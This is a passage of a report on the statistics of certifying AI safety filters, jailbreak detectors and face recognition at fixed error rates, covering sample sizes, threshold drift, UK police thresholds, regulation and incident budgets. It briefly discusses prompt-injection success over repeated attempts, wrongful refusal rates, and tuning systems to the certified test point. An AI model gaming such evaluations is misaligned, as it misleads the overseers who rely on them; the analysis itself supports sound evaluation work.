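If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% at that rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, about 47,000 if one fails, and about 63,000 if two fail.

A system needs a true failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, it would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, compared with 74% at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

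Ranking two such systems takes far more data. A tester needs about 235,000 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000. Importance sampling can reduce the number if the tester has the model's weights. The trials also have to cover the intended use, because 30,000 responses to the same ten queries provide little evidence of how a system will respond to an eleventh.

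### How many harmless items a comparison needs

Comparing two detectors at a fixed FPR involves two sources of noise. The test contains a limited number of harmful items, and the tester has to estimate each threshold from a limited number of harmless ones. A formula from Koopmeiners and Feng (2011), in *Asymptotic properties of the sequential empirical ROC, PPV and NPV curves*, covers both:

variance of the measured TPR ≈ TPR × (1 − TPR)/m + s² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/n

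Here m is the number of harmful items, n is the number of harmless items, and s is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen FPR. The slope matters because ROC curves are often very steep at low FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, detector B's curve has a slope of about 59, so an error of 0.05 percentage points in the FPR moves the TPR by about 3 percentage points.

The next table shows how many harmless items are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in TPR at the usual 5% significance level. The numbers come from applying the formula to two detectors with curves close to B's and independent errors, tested on 5,000 harmful items.

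| True difference in TPR | Harmless items at 1% FPR | Harmless items at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 180 | 1,400 |
| 10 points | 770 | 6,000 |
| 5 points | 4,000 | 32,000 |

The smallest sample sizes are too low. The formula assumes that many harmless items score above the threshold, but at 0.1% FPR only one or two of 1,400 would. A sensible minimum is 10,000 harmless items at 0.1% FPR, or 1,000 at 1%, so that about ten score above the threshold. Even then, the actual FPR can easily be a third higher or lower than intended. The test set with 40 harmless prompts was far too small for either rate.

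Having too few harmful items can also limit the measurement. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 known positives are enough to measure a detector's TPR to within about 10 points either way, but finding that many can be difficult when violations are rare. Confirming a flip may take more than 100. Detector B's 36-point lead over A at an FPR of 0.1% is easy to detect, but A leads B by only about 3 points at an FPR of 30%, and confirming that lead takes around 1,000 harmful items.

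To establish a flip, a tester has to confirm both that system A leads at one tolerated error rate and that system B leads at another. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting each lead, and the results are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Testers will therefore often fail to confirm a real flip.

### Why the FPR changes in use

Suppose an operator picks the threshold that gives exactly 5% false alarms on a test set. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this 1,000 times and found that the true false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in about half of the runs. The threshold varies between samples because the highest-scoring harmless items in each may, by chance, score a little lower or higher than usual.

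Tong and colleagues propose a stricter threshold that leaves a margin for this:

1. Set aside n harmless items that played no part in training the detector, and sort them by score.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the chance that its true FPR is above the limit. If k of the n items score at or below the threshold, that chance is at most the sum of C(n, j) × (1 − limit)^j × limit^(n − j) for j from k to n.
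3. Choose the lowest threshold for which this chance is at most 5%.

With 10,000 harmless items and a limit of 0.1%, an operator can let only four of them, not ten, score above the threshold. Detector B would then catch about 47% of harmful items instead of 52%.

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the smallest n for which any threshold can meet this standard as log(0.05)/log(1 − limit). The minimum is 59 harmless items for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 3/n rule applies again here because, at this minimum, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest harmless score and allow no false alarms in the sample.

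This margin covers only chance differences between samples, not changes in the kinds of requests users send. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents on replies from two models. The thresholds produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each model, so by the 3/n rule, the true FPRs should have been below about 1.6%. But on new harmless replies with different request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance in the first sample can't plausibly explain increases that large.

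An update to the underlying model can have the same effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes' thresholds for a 1% FPR and left them unchanged when a new version replaced the model. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which is almost exactly the FPR at which the curves for detectors A and B cross. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have missed these shifts. In the nine comparisons for which they report the result, resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average FPR back to within 4% of its target.

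Thresholds that drift by different amounts can create a flip where nothing shows that the ROC curves cross. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested GradSafe, a jailbreak detector that uses the chat model's gradients, which show how training on a prompt would change the model. On Llama-2, they set thresholds for a 5% FPR in two ways:

| Source of the thresholds | Jailbreaks MTK caught | Jailbreaks GradSafe caught |
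|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | 96.5% | 77.5% |
| Real users' prompts | 57.0% | 69.7% |

MTK's lead in the first row is misleading because, with those thresholds, its FPR on real users' prompts was 23.6%, compared with 7.8% for GradSafe. In the second row, where both detectors had FPRs close to 5%, GradSafe was ahead. The curated thresholds came from only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely raise the FPR above about 9%.

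A change in the base rate doesn't by itself alter a filter's FPR, but a larger share of difficult questions can raise selective risk in systems that decline to answer some questions. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system on customer requests, some of which were outside its scope. When such requests rose to 30% of traffic, only 75% of its answers were right. Adjusting for the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. If the right answers to the same kinds of requests change, the operator can't detect this from unlabelled traffic and needs newly labelled examples.

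### Why searching for a flip finds one

If two detectors are equally good at every FPR, their measured ROC curves will still differ by chance, with one slightly ahead at some FPRs and the other ahead elsewhere. The measured curves will cross on almost any test, so a visible crossing is very weak evidence that the true curves cross.

Testing each difference for significance doesn't solve this if the tester tries many thresholds and reports the best result. Medical researchers have long had this problem when looking for the tumour marker level that best separates patients who do well from those who do badly. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned that trying every level raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to around 40%. After such a search, a p-value of 0.002 is only as strong as an ordinary 0.05.

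*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* shows how misleading it can be to search for the best cut-off. In one group of brain-tumour patients, the best cut-off linked high activity of a gene to shorter survival, with a p-value of 0.0041, but correcting for the search raised the p-value to 0.094. In another group, the best cut-off linked high activity to longer survival.

To tell a flip from noise, a tester can choose two false positive rates (FPRs) in advance and count a flip only if one detector is significantly ahead at the first rate and significantly behind at the second. Chance will rarely produce both results.

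### A short test for a claimed flip

A claimed flip deserves to influence a decision if it passes four checks.

1. **Paired items.** Both systems should face the same items, so that an unusually hard set affects both. In an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, comparing accuracies of 95% and 90% takes 438 patients if both methods examine everyone, but 435 for each method if they examine different people. Repeated runs matter too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses on only 92.5% of prompts. Testers can measure this variation by rerunning the same setting and comparing it with the change between settings. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that if 5% of a judge's verdicts change on a plain rerun, detecting a further 5 points of change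 takes about 185 items.

2. **Simultaneous bands.** Unless the tester named the two error rates in advance, the flip should meet Yang's criterion for pass@k crossings, which uses a band that covers the whole difference curve at once.

3. **Enough cases beyond the threshold.** At the stricter rate, about ten harmless items should score above each detector's threshold, and preferably more. The tester should also measure both detectors' actual FPRs on separate harmless items, since a gap between those can produce a flip by itself. For rare failures over repeated use, the equivalent is a reasonable number of queries with a failure, rather than many failures on one query.

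4. **Replication on new data.** The same system should lead at the same rates on items that played no part in finding the flip, ideally from another source. The apparent reversal between DeBERTa and RoBERTa at 1% and 5% FPR failed this check on all three larger test sets.

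## Error rates that regulators and laboratories already fix

Testers of face recognition have long ranked algorithms at a stated error rate. In the simplest task, one-to-one comparison, the algorithm scores how similar two photos are and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A passport gate does this when it checks a traveller's face against the passport photo. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that the algorithm accepts, which corresponds to a filter's FPR. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects, which corresponds to the share of harmful items that a filter misses.

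The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition algorithms. It sets each algorithm's threshold to meet a fixed false match rate (FMR), then ranks the algorithms by their false non-match rate (FNMR). The fixed FMR is 0.00001 for mugshots and 0.000001 (one false match in a million comparisons of different people) for several other kinds of photo.

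Even a false match rate of one in a million can produce frequent errors when police search a whole database for one face. If each of N photos has an independent chance f of falsely matching, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, the same formula as the any-failure rate. With f at one in a million, a search of 180,000 photos would return a wrong person 16% of the time, and a search of 19 million almost always would. To keep that chance at 0.3% with 19 million photos, f would have to be about one in six billion.

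NIST's tests of one-to-many face searches fix the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that still return somebody. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST's 2023 results compared how often algorithms missed the right person at a threshold that limited this rate to 0.003, or three such searches in a thousand.

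NIST (2021) also distinguishes identification, which uses a threshold, from investigation, which doesn't. In an investigation, the software returns its best candidates, however poor the matches are, and a person looks through them. The algorithm only has to put the right face near the top of each list. Identification is harder because one threshold has to suit every search, so scores from a sharp photo and a dark one must be comparable.

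### Ranks that change with the task

According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*, the algorithm ROC_020 had the fourth-lowest FNMR when NIST compared mugshots with mugshots, and the fifth-lowest on pairs of border photos. It came 14th when one of the photos showed a face turned at least 45 degrees, so at least ten of the algorithms that beat it on turned faces had not beaten it on mugshots. The kind of photo probably explains most of these changes in rank, although NIST also sets an FMR for mugshots that is ten times as high as for several other kinds of photo.

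Ranks alone can exaggerate such changes, because a small difference in accuracy can move an algorithm several places when many algorithms have similar accuracy. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, reported that the gaps in accuracy between algorithms were narrowing.

A website for adults might turn away anyone its age-estimation software judges from their face to be under 25, which leaves a margin for error above the legal age of 18. A higher cut-off lets fewer children in but turns more adults away. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results*, found that the ranking of algorithms changed with these cut-offs, as well as with demographic group, image resolution and the weight given to different ages.

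NIST now also requires new entrants to its one-to-many face recognition test to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This should keep weak algorithms out, though in principle it could also exclude one that searches well but does badly on one-to-one pairs.

### The British police threshold

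British police search the Police National Database for faces from security cameras, phones and social media. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the database at about 19 million photos of people in custody and searches at about 25,000 a month. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every potential match.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind these searches, made by the company Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's photo was in the database, and in 3,914 it wasn't.

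With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The results with a threshold were:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
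| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A looser threshold can make the algorithm more or less unequal, depending on the measure. At 0.80, searches for Black women produced false positives almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. Loosening the threshold to 0.70 reduced that ratio to about five but increased the difference between the two false positive rates from 10 percentage points to 57.

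Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but made the miss rates unequal across groups. The algorithm found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of white volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. At 0.80 it found at least 98.7% of each group, and its rate for Black volunteers was half a percentage point higher than for white volunteers, a difference small enough to be chance. The two errors also harm different people, since a false positive can make a suspect of someone whose photo is in the database, while a miss can leave a crime unsolved.

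The 3,914 searches at 0.90 produced no false positives, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.08%. But the searches used only 401 people's faces, and if each person, rather than each search, counts as an independent trial, the limit rises to about 0.7%.

The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If false matches were independent, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photos. The real figure could be quite different, because it also depends on the mix of people in the database and how the algorithm scales its scores.

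Police chiefs learned of the unequal error rates in September 2024 from the laboratory's earlier findings. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the next month because forces complained about getting fewer investigative leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to the council's documents.

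Ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and the final report arrived in April 2025, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public learned of it only when the Home Office published the report that December. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

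### What the police lost

The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and incorrect potential matches, so it doesn't measure how many useful leads were lost at the higher threshold. The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate of that loss.

Suppose police ran similar searches in both periods and the higher threshold still found at least 92% of the people who were in the database, as the 0.90 setting did in the test.

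1. At most 15% of searches can then have been for people in the database (14% ÷ 0.92). A larger share would have produced matches in more than 14% of searches.
2. Under the old threshold, those searches could account for at most 15 of the 56 searches in every 100 that returned a match.
3. At least 41 of the other 85 searches must therefore have returned only wrong people, a false positive rate of about 48%.

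On these assumptions, nearly all the lost matches were false ones, and the police gave up very little by raising the threshold.

The higher threshold may also have removed many right matches. The volunteers' photos were generally good, but a frame from a security camera may be dark or blurred, and the right match may then score far lower. The National Physical Laboratory warns that the threshold may need to change with image quality. Police could settle the question by counting how many matches investigators later confirmed at each threshold, but the published figures don't include that count.

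The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's own summary, the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. That doesn't narrow it down much, because every threshold from about 0.80 down met that description in the laboratory's test, with false positive rates ranging from 2.7% to 32.6%. A high detection rate alone is almost no guide to how many innocent people a search brings up.

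Two police forces that use the same software and threshold could have very different false positive rates, because the rate depends on whose photos they search for. At a threshold of 0.70, the rate was about 34% when the laboratory weighted every group equally and 13% when it weighted the groups by arrest numbers. The second figure was lower because most of the people arrested were white men, who had a lower false positive rate.

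### Setting a limit on unequal errors

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm which, it says, "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". This is a claim about certain thresholds, so it protects people only if police keep the software at one of them. MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, described a similar condition for the live system that London's police use to scan passing crowds. In an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory, differences between groups were statistically insignificant at thresholds of 0.6 or above. (The 0.6 is on a different scale from Cognitec's thresholds.)

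"No significant variation" is also a weak standard for a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec algorithm's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women and men. With 401 volunteers, the laboratory judged differences of this size too small to be statistically significant. One of its definitions counts a system as equitable if the variation isn't statistically significant, so an algorithm could pass more easily in a smaller study.

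In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead to follow up, and some users had searched with blurred photos or photos showing several faces. Human review is the main safeguard when the threshold is loose, so these failures matter more at the setting the police went back to.

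British law has not set an acceptable error rate for police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that police forces take different approaches because they have no legal standard to follow. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

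Any legal limit would have to specify what the errors are counted out of. Bot Mutiny also reports on a five-month trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia. Police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and received nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error per 153,000 faces, but the errors could be as high as 7% of alerts if every arrest followed its own correct alert and there were no other alerts. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

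### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act classes remote face recognition as high-risk, along with AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 9(8) requires developers to test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act's thresholds are pass marks for the whole system, such as a maximum FNMR, not the score cut-offs that this report calls thresholds.

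The EU AI Act sets no pass marks, and the developer chooses both the measure and the value. Article 9(5) requires the risk left after all precautions to be acceptable, but it doesn't give a number either. Defining the pass mark in advance prevents a developer from running the test first and then picking the error rate at which its system looks best.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The developer must declare that level and the measures used in the instructions for use. Two developers could therefore declare different measures, or the same measure at different operating points, and a buyer could not rank their systems. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and methods of measurement, which could reduce this problem.

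For face recognition, Article 14(5) of the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer let through 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both. But two reviewers looking at the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

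The Act originally set these duties to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each severe risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. That decision must include a safety margin. Each company sets its own tiers and margin, so the code, like the Act, does not fix an error rate for safeguards.

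### A medical device with two pass marks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used numerical targets in authorising IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Its pivotal trial had preset targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Sensitivity is the medical name for the TPR, and specificity is 1 − FPR, so the second target tolerated an FPR of 17.5%.

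The device beat both, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in 2018.

A false positive rate of 17.5% would be far too high for a chatbot's filter. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, a device that only just met the targets would catch 85 and send about 158 healthy people for further examination. Those false positives are tolerable because the examination is safe and the disease can cause blindness.

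Setting targets for both sensitivity and specificity also stops a developer from meeting the sensitivity target by flagging every patient. But the targets don't rank the devices that pass. A device with 95% sensitivity and 83% specificity passes, and so does one with 86% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A clinic choosing between them still has to decide whether missed cases or false alarms matter more.

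The targets applied only to this trial. The FDA's rule for later devices of the same kind requires companies to measure sensitivity and specificity but doesn't state minimum values for either.

### What AI laboratories fix

The 2025 safety policies of three leading AI laboratories described acceptable safeguards in words and set no maximum miss rate or FPR. Anthropic required its strongest safeguards of the time to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind had a governance body decide whether to approve a safety case, a written argument that the precautions are adequate.

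Laboratories publish figures for wrongly refused requests. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an improved version of its constitutional classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations. In January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. If nearly all of these refusals were mistakes, then out of a million harmless requests a day, the earlier version would wrongly refuse about 3,800 more than a system without it, and the newer version would wrongly refuse about 500.

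These are measured results, not published limits, but a limit on refusals works much like NIST's fixed FMR. The share of ordinary traffic that the developer is willing to refuse determines the threshold and the miss rate. To check a refusal rate of 0.05%, the developer needs about 20,000 harmless requests for ten to score above the threshold, and more to compare two filters.

Laboratories also choose the number of attempts themselves. OpenAI gave pass@12 for hacking challenges in several of its 2025 system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. For requests that a model should refuse, the same cards gave the share of safe responses, which is a single-attempt rate. Anthropic reports prompt-injection results for both one attempt and several.

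US minimum standards are due on 31 January 2027 under a voluntary accord of September 2026 between the White House and AI companies. The standards could set an error rate and a number of attempts, or leave both to the companies, as the EU's rules do.

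## Choosing which error rate to certify

Officials who write safety standards for AI can choose among at least five rules. They can set one error rate for every system, derive a rate from each system's expected use and harm, or require a minimum performance at several rates. They can also make developers publish the whole performance curve without a pass mark, or approve only systems that match or beat a reference system at every error rate. When two systems' curves cross, the choice of rule can determine which one reaches the market.

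### One fixed rate for every system

A single rate is easy to check and hard to bargain over. It also makes results comparable, as in NIST's face recognition tests.

The same error rate can mean very different amounts of harm. At one failure per million queries, a system with a million queries a day fails about once a day, while a system with 1,000 queries a day fails about once in three years. A rate that suits a recipe assistant could also be far too high for software that calculates medicine doses.

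Safety engineers deal with the second problem by fixing one rate for each level of severity. These are the limits for aircraft systems in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|
| Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
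| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels", each ten times stricter than the one below. For a system that works continuously, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and level 4 at most one in 100 million. For a system that acts only in rare emergencies, the standard counts failures per emergency, with limits from 1 in 10 at level 1 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. Levels like these make a fixed error rate much more sensible, but a heavily used system still causes more incidents than a lightly used one with the same error rate.

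Requiring zero failures in testing is also a fixed rule, but an agent that sometimes fails can still pass. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that an agent must obey every safety rule in all of three to five trials of each test case before a company releases it. An agent that breaks a rule 1% of the time would pass a test of 20 cases, with five trials each, 37% of the time. With 100 cases, it would pass less than 1% of the time, so a developer could make the test much easier by writing fewer cases.

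### A rate derived from use and harm

Suppose a system will handle n uses a year and the public will tolerate at most m incidents a year on average. The failure rate per use must then be at most m/n.

Angell and colleagues point out that at one failure per million queries, a system that handles a million queries a day produces about one harmful output a day. That is about 365 a year. If the public will tolerate only one a year, the failure rate can be no higher than 1 in 365 million. These figures are averages, so a system that fails once a day on average will fail at least twice on about a quarter of days. A regulator who wants no more than ten incidents a year in 95% of years has to aim for an average of about six a year.

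Aviation's limit of one in a billion comes from a similar budget, which British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA describes the steps:

1. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that 10% of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which left one per 10 million hours for such failures.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

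The 10% and the 100 were rough guesses. The FAA keeps the result because aircraft designed to this guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar budget for AI, in which each condition's share also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose the limit is one failure per million uses, and 1% of queries are about medicines. If the regulator gives medicines half of the budget, the system is allowed to fail on 1 in 20,000 medical queries and on about 1 in 2 million others. That limit looks lax for medicines, so the regulator would probably want to give them a smaller share.

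The tolerable number of incidents, m, should be lower for worse harms. Each step in the aviation table cuts the limit by a factor of 100. If an AI regulator did the same and tolerated 365 incidents a year of the mildest harm, it would tolerate about four a year of the next harm and one every 27 years of the harm after that.

The choice of error rate also depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A company can reverse a mistaken refund, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they have spread. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) limits its argument to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. A failure rate describes the danger well in such settings. Where a single action could be disastrous, the regulator should set the tolerated risk for the system's whole life. Tolerating a 1% chance of disaster over ten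 years, at a million uses a day, means limiting the failure rate to about 1 in 365 billion uses. No test could confirm a rate that low, so the regulator would need other grounds for approval, such as evidence that the system can't take the harmful action at all.

### How a second line of defence changes the choice of filter

A filter can miss more harmful requests when the model behind it also refuses them. Suppose the invented chatbot, which receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, is allowed one harmful answer a day. If the model refuses 99% of the harmful requests that reach it, the filter can miss 10% of them. If the model refuses 99.8%, the filter can miss half.

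| Model refuses | Filter may miss | False alarms a day with detector A | With detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 206,000 | 262,000 |
| 99.8% | 50% | 18,000 | 700 |

Filter A is better for the first model and filter B is far better for the second, although both models have the same traffic and incident budget. A regulator therefore can't choose a sensible error rate for a filter without knowing which model it protects.

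The calculation also assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. The FAA warns that failures may not be independent in practice and expects manufacturers to check for shared causes. If the filter fails on every request that the model fails on, ten harmful answers get through each day in the first case instead of one.

### Attackers and the number of attempts

Someone who wants a harmful answer doesn't send random queries, so m/n can badly understate the danger from deliberate misuse. For misuse, n should be the number of people who try in a year, and the failure rate should be the chance that a given person succeeds within the k attempts available to them.

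If 1,000 people attack a model and at most ten may succeed, the any-failure rate at k (the chance of at least one failure in k attempts) must be at most 1%. In Anthropic's prompt-injection test, Claude Fable 5.1 would just meet that limit if attackers stopped after 15 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 would not. For a model that anyone can download, the regulator has to assume a large k, because nobody can ban its users.

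*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance. Levy and Perl's method measures failures from natural variation, such as glare on a camera, and leaves out deliberate attacks, so a certificate based on it would provide very little evidence about misuse.

### What if nobody knows n or m?

The incident budget depends on forecasts that nobody can make well. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that limits on estimated risk may also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. For example, a developer could claim that few people will use the system.

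A regulator can avoid forecasting n by capping it. If testing shows that a system fails at most once in 10 million uses, and the regulator tolerates ten incidents a year, the certificate covers 100 million uses a year. A developer who wants more traffic has to prove a lower failure rate. *CENTRY* (2026) goes further by giving each component of a system's risk its own limit and updating the estimates during use, because risk depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself.

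Someone still has to choose m, and for rare disasters someone has to estimate the chance of harm from little data. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use limits on risk to help set them. That is good advice for catastrophes testers can't count, such as a chatbot contributing to an epidemic, but less so for everyday failures they can count, such as a chatbot giving a wrong dose.

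A budget for each system also doesn't cap the total number of incidents across all systems. If 50 systems each stay within one incident a year, the public may still face 50 a year.

### A minimum at several rates

A regulator can instead require minimum performance at several operating points. This protects operators with different needs and catches a system that does very well at one false-positive rate and badly at another.

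Requiring a system to pass at several error rates can reject systems that are good at only one of them. Suppose a filter must catch 60% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 1% and 92% at a rate of 30%. Detector A meets only the second requirement and detector B only the first, so the regulator rejects both, although each is the best choice for some operators. Each extra requirement also makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. A filter with a 90% chance of passing each of five requirements has a 59% chance of passing them all if the results are independent, and up to 90% if they are correlated.

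The regulator can avoid most of this by certifying a system only for a stated range of FPRs. B's certificate might cover FPRs up to 5%, with minimums only inside that range, and an operator who wanted to run B at 30% would need a different filter. Someone would have to check the settings operators use, because a narrow certificate would otherwise be easy to ignore.

### Publishing the curve without a pass mark

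If developers publish whole curves, nobody has to choose one rate for everyone. A hospital and a games company can each read off the performance at the rate they need, using their own base rates and costs. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly want developers to report capability, robustness and governance separately instead of combining them in one safety score.

Publishing the error curve still leaves the operator to choose the threshold, and the operator often doesn't bear the harm from errors. British police chiefs had figures on their face-search algorithm's unequal errors when they went back to the looser threshold, so having that information did not protect the people the software wrongly matched.

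Supporters of publication can reply that outsiders could have objected if they had seen the figures at the time. That is plausible, and it is a reason to publish the operating point in use alongside the curve. Publication takes little effort and makes every other rule easier to enforce. But if it were the only rule, anyone could sell a dangerous system as long as they published an accurate curve.

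### Approving only systems that dominate a reference

Under the last rule, a new system must do at least as well as a reference system at every operating point. Nobody has to pick a tolerated error rate, and no operator is worse off after switching. European transport regulators use a similar principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

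Requiring full dominance is too strict. It would reject nearly every new filter, often because the curves cross at a false positive rate that nobody would use. The regulator has to limit the comparison to a practical range of false positive rates and allow a small margin for noise.

A harder problem arises when the reference changes. If the margin is one percentage point and each approved system becomes the next reference, ten generations could lose ten points without failing a test. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because each developer compares its model with a recent one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier models a "slippery slope" when developers release model weights to the public.

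Permanently keeping the original reference stops this drift in quality, but not the growth in use. Ten times as many uses at the same failure rate still produce ten times as many incidents. The rule is therefore most useful for updates. A developer could show that a new version is no worse than the certified one across the certified range, and an incident budget could limit the total number of incidents.

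### Tuning to the certified point

When approval depends on one operating point, developers have a reason to improve that point at the expense of others. Suppose a regulator certifies filters at an FPR of 1%, and a developer retrains detector A until it behaves like detector B. The regulator sees a large improvement, because the catch rate at 1% rises from 41% to 67%. The developer has done nothing dishonest, but the catch rate falls by three points for an operator who runs the filter at an FPR of 30%.

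Choosing the best of several results has a similar effect. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions and submits the one with the best result, and chance moves each result by about two points, the winner will look almost four points better than it is.

Ulurmak and Kurban connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Diesel engines are a well-documented example. According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, seven manufacturers sold 1.3 million heavy diesel engines that passed its emissions test but turned off their emission controls during highway driving. On the road they emitted up to three times the current level of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers agreed to spend more than a billion dollars, including a civil penalty of $83.4 million, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion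 Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). Caterpillar, one of the seven, denied the violations in the EPA's *Consent Decree* with the company.

US engine rules now contain versions of three remedies that a regulator could apply to AI.

*Exhaust Test Procedures for Heavy-duty Engines*, part of the US federal code (eCFR), lets the EPA choose up to three additional combinations of speed and load at which to test some engines. The EPA tells the manufacturer its choices before the test. Emissions at each additional point may be no more than 10% above the level predicted from the engine's results at the regular points.

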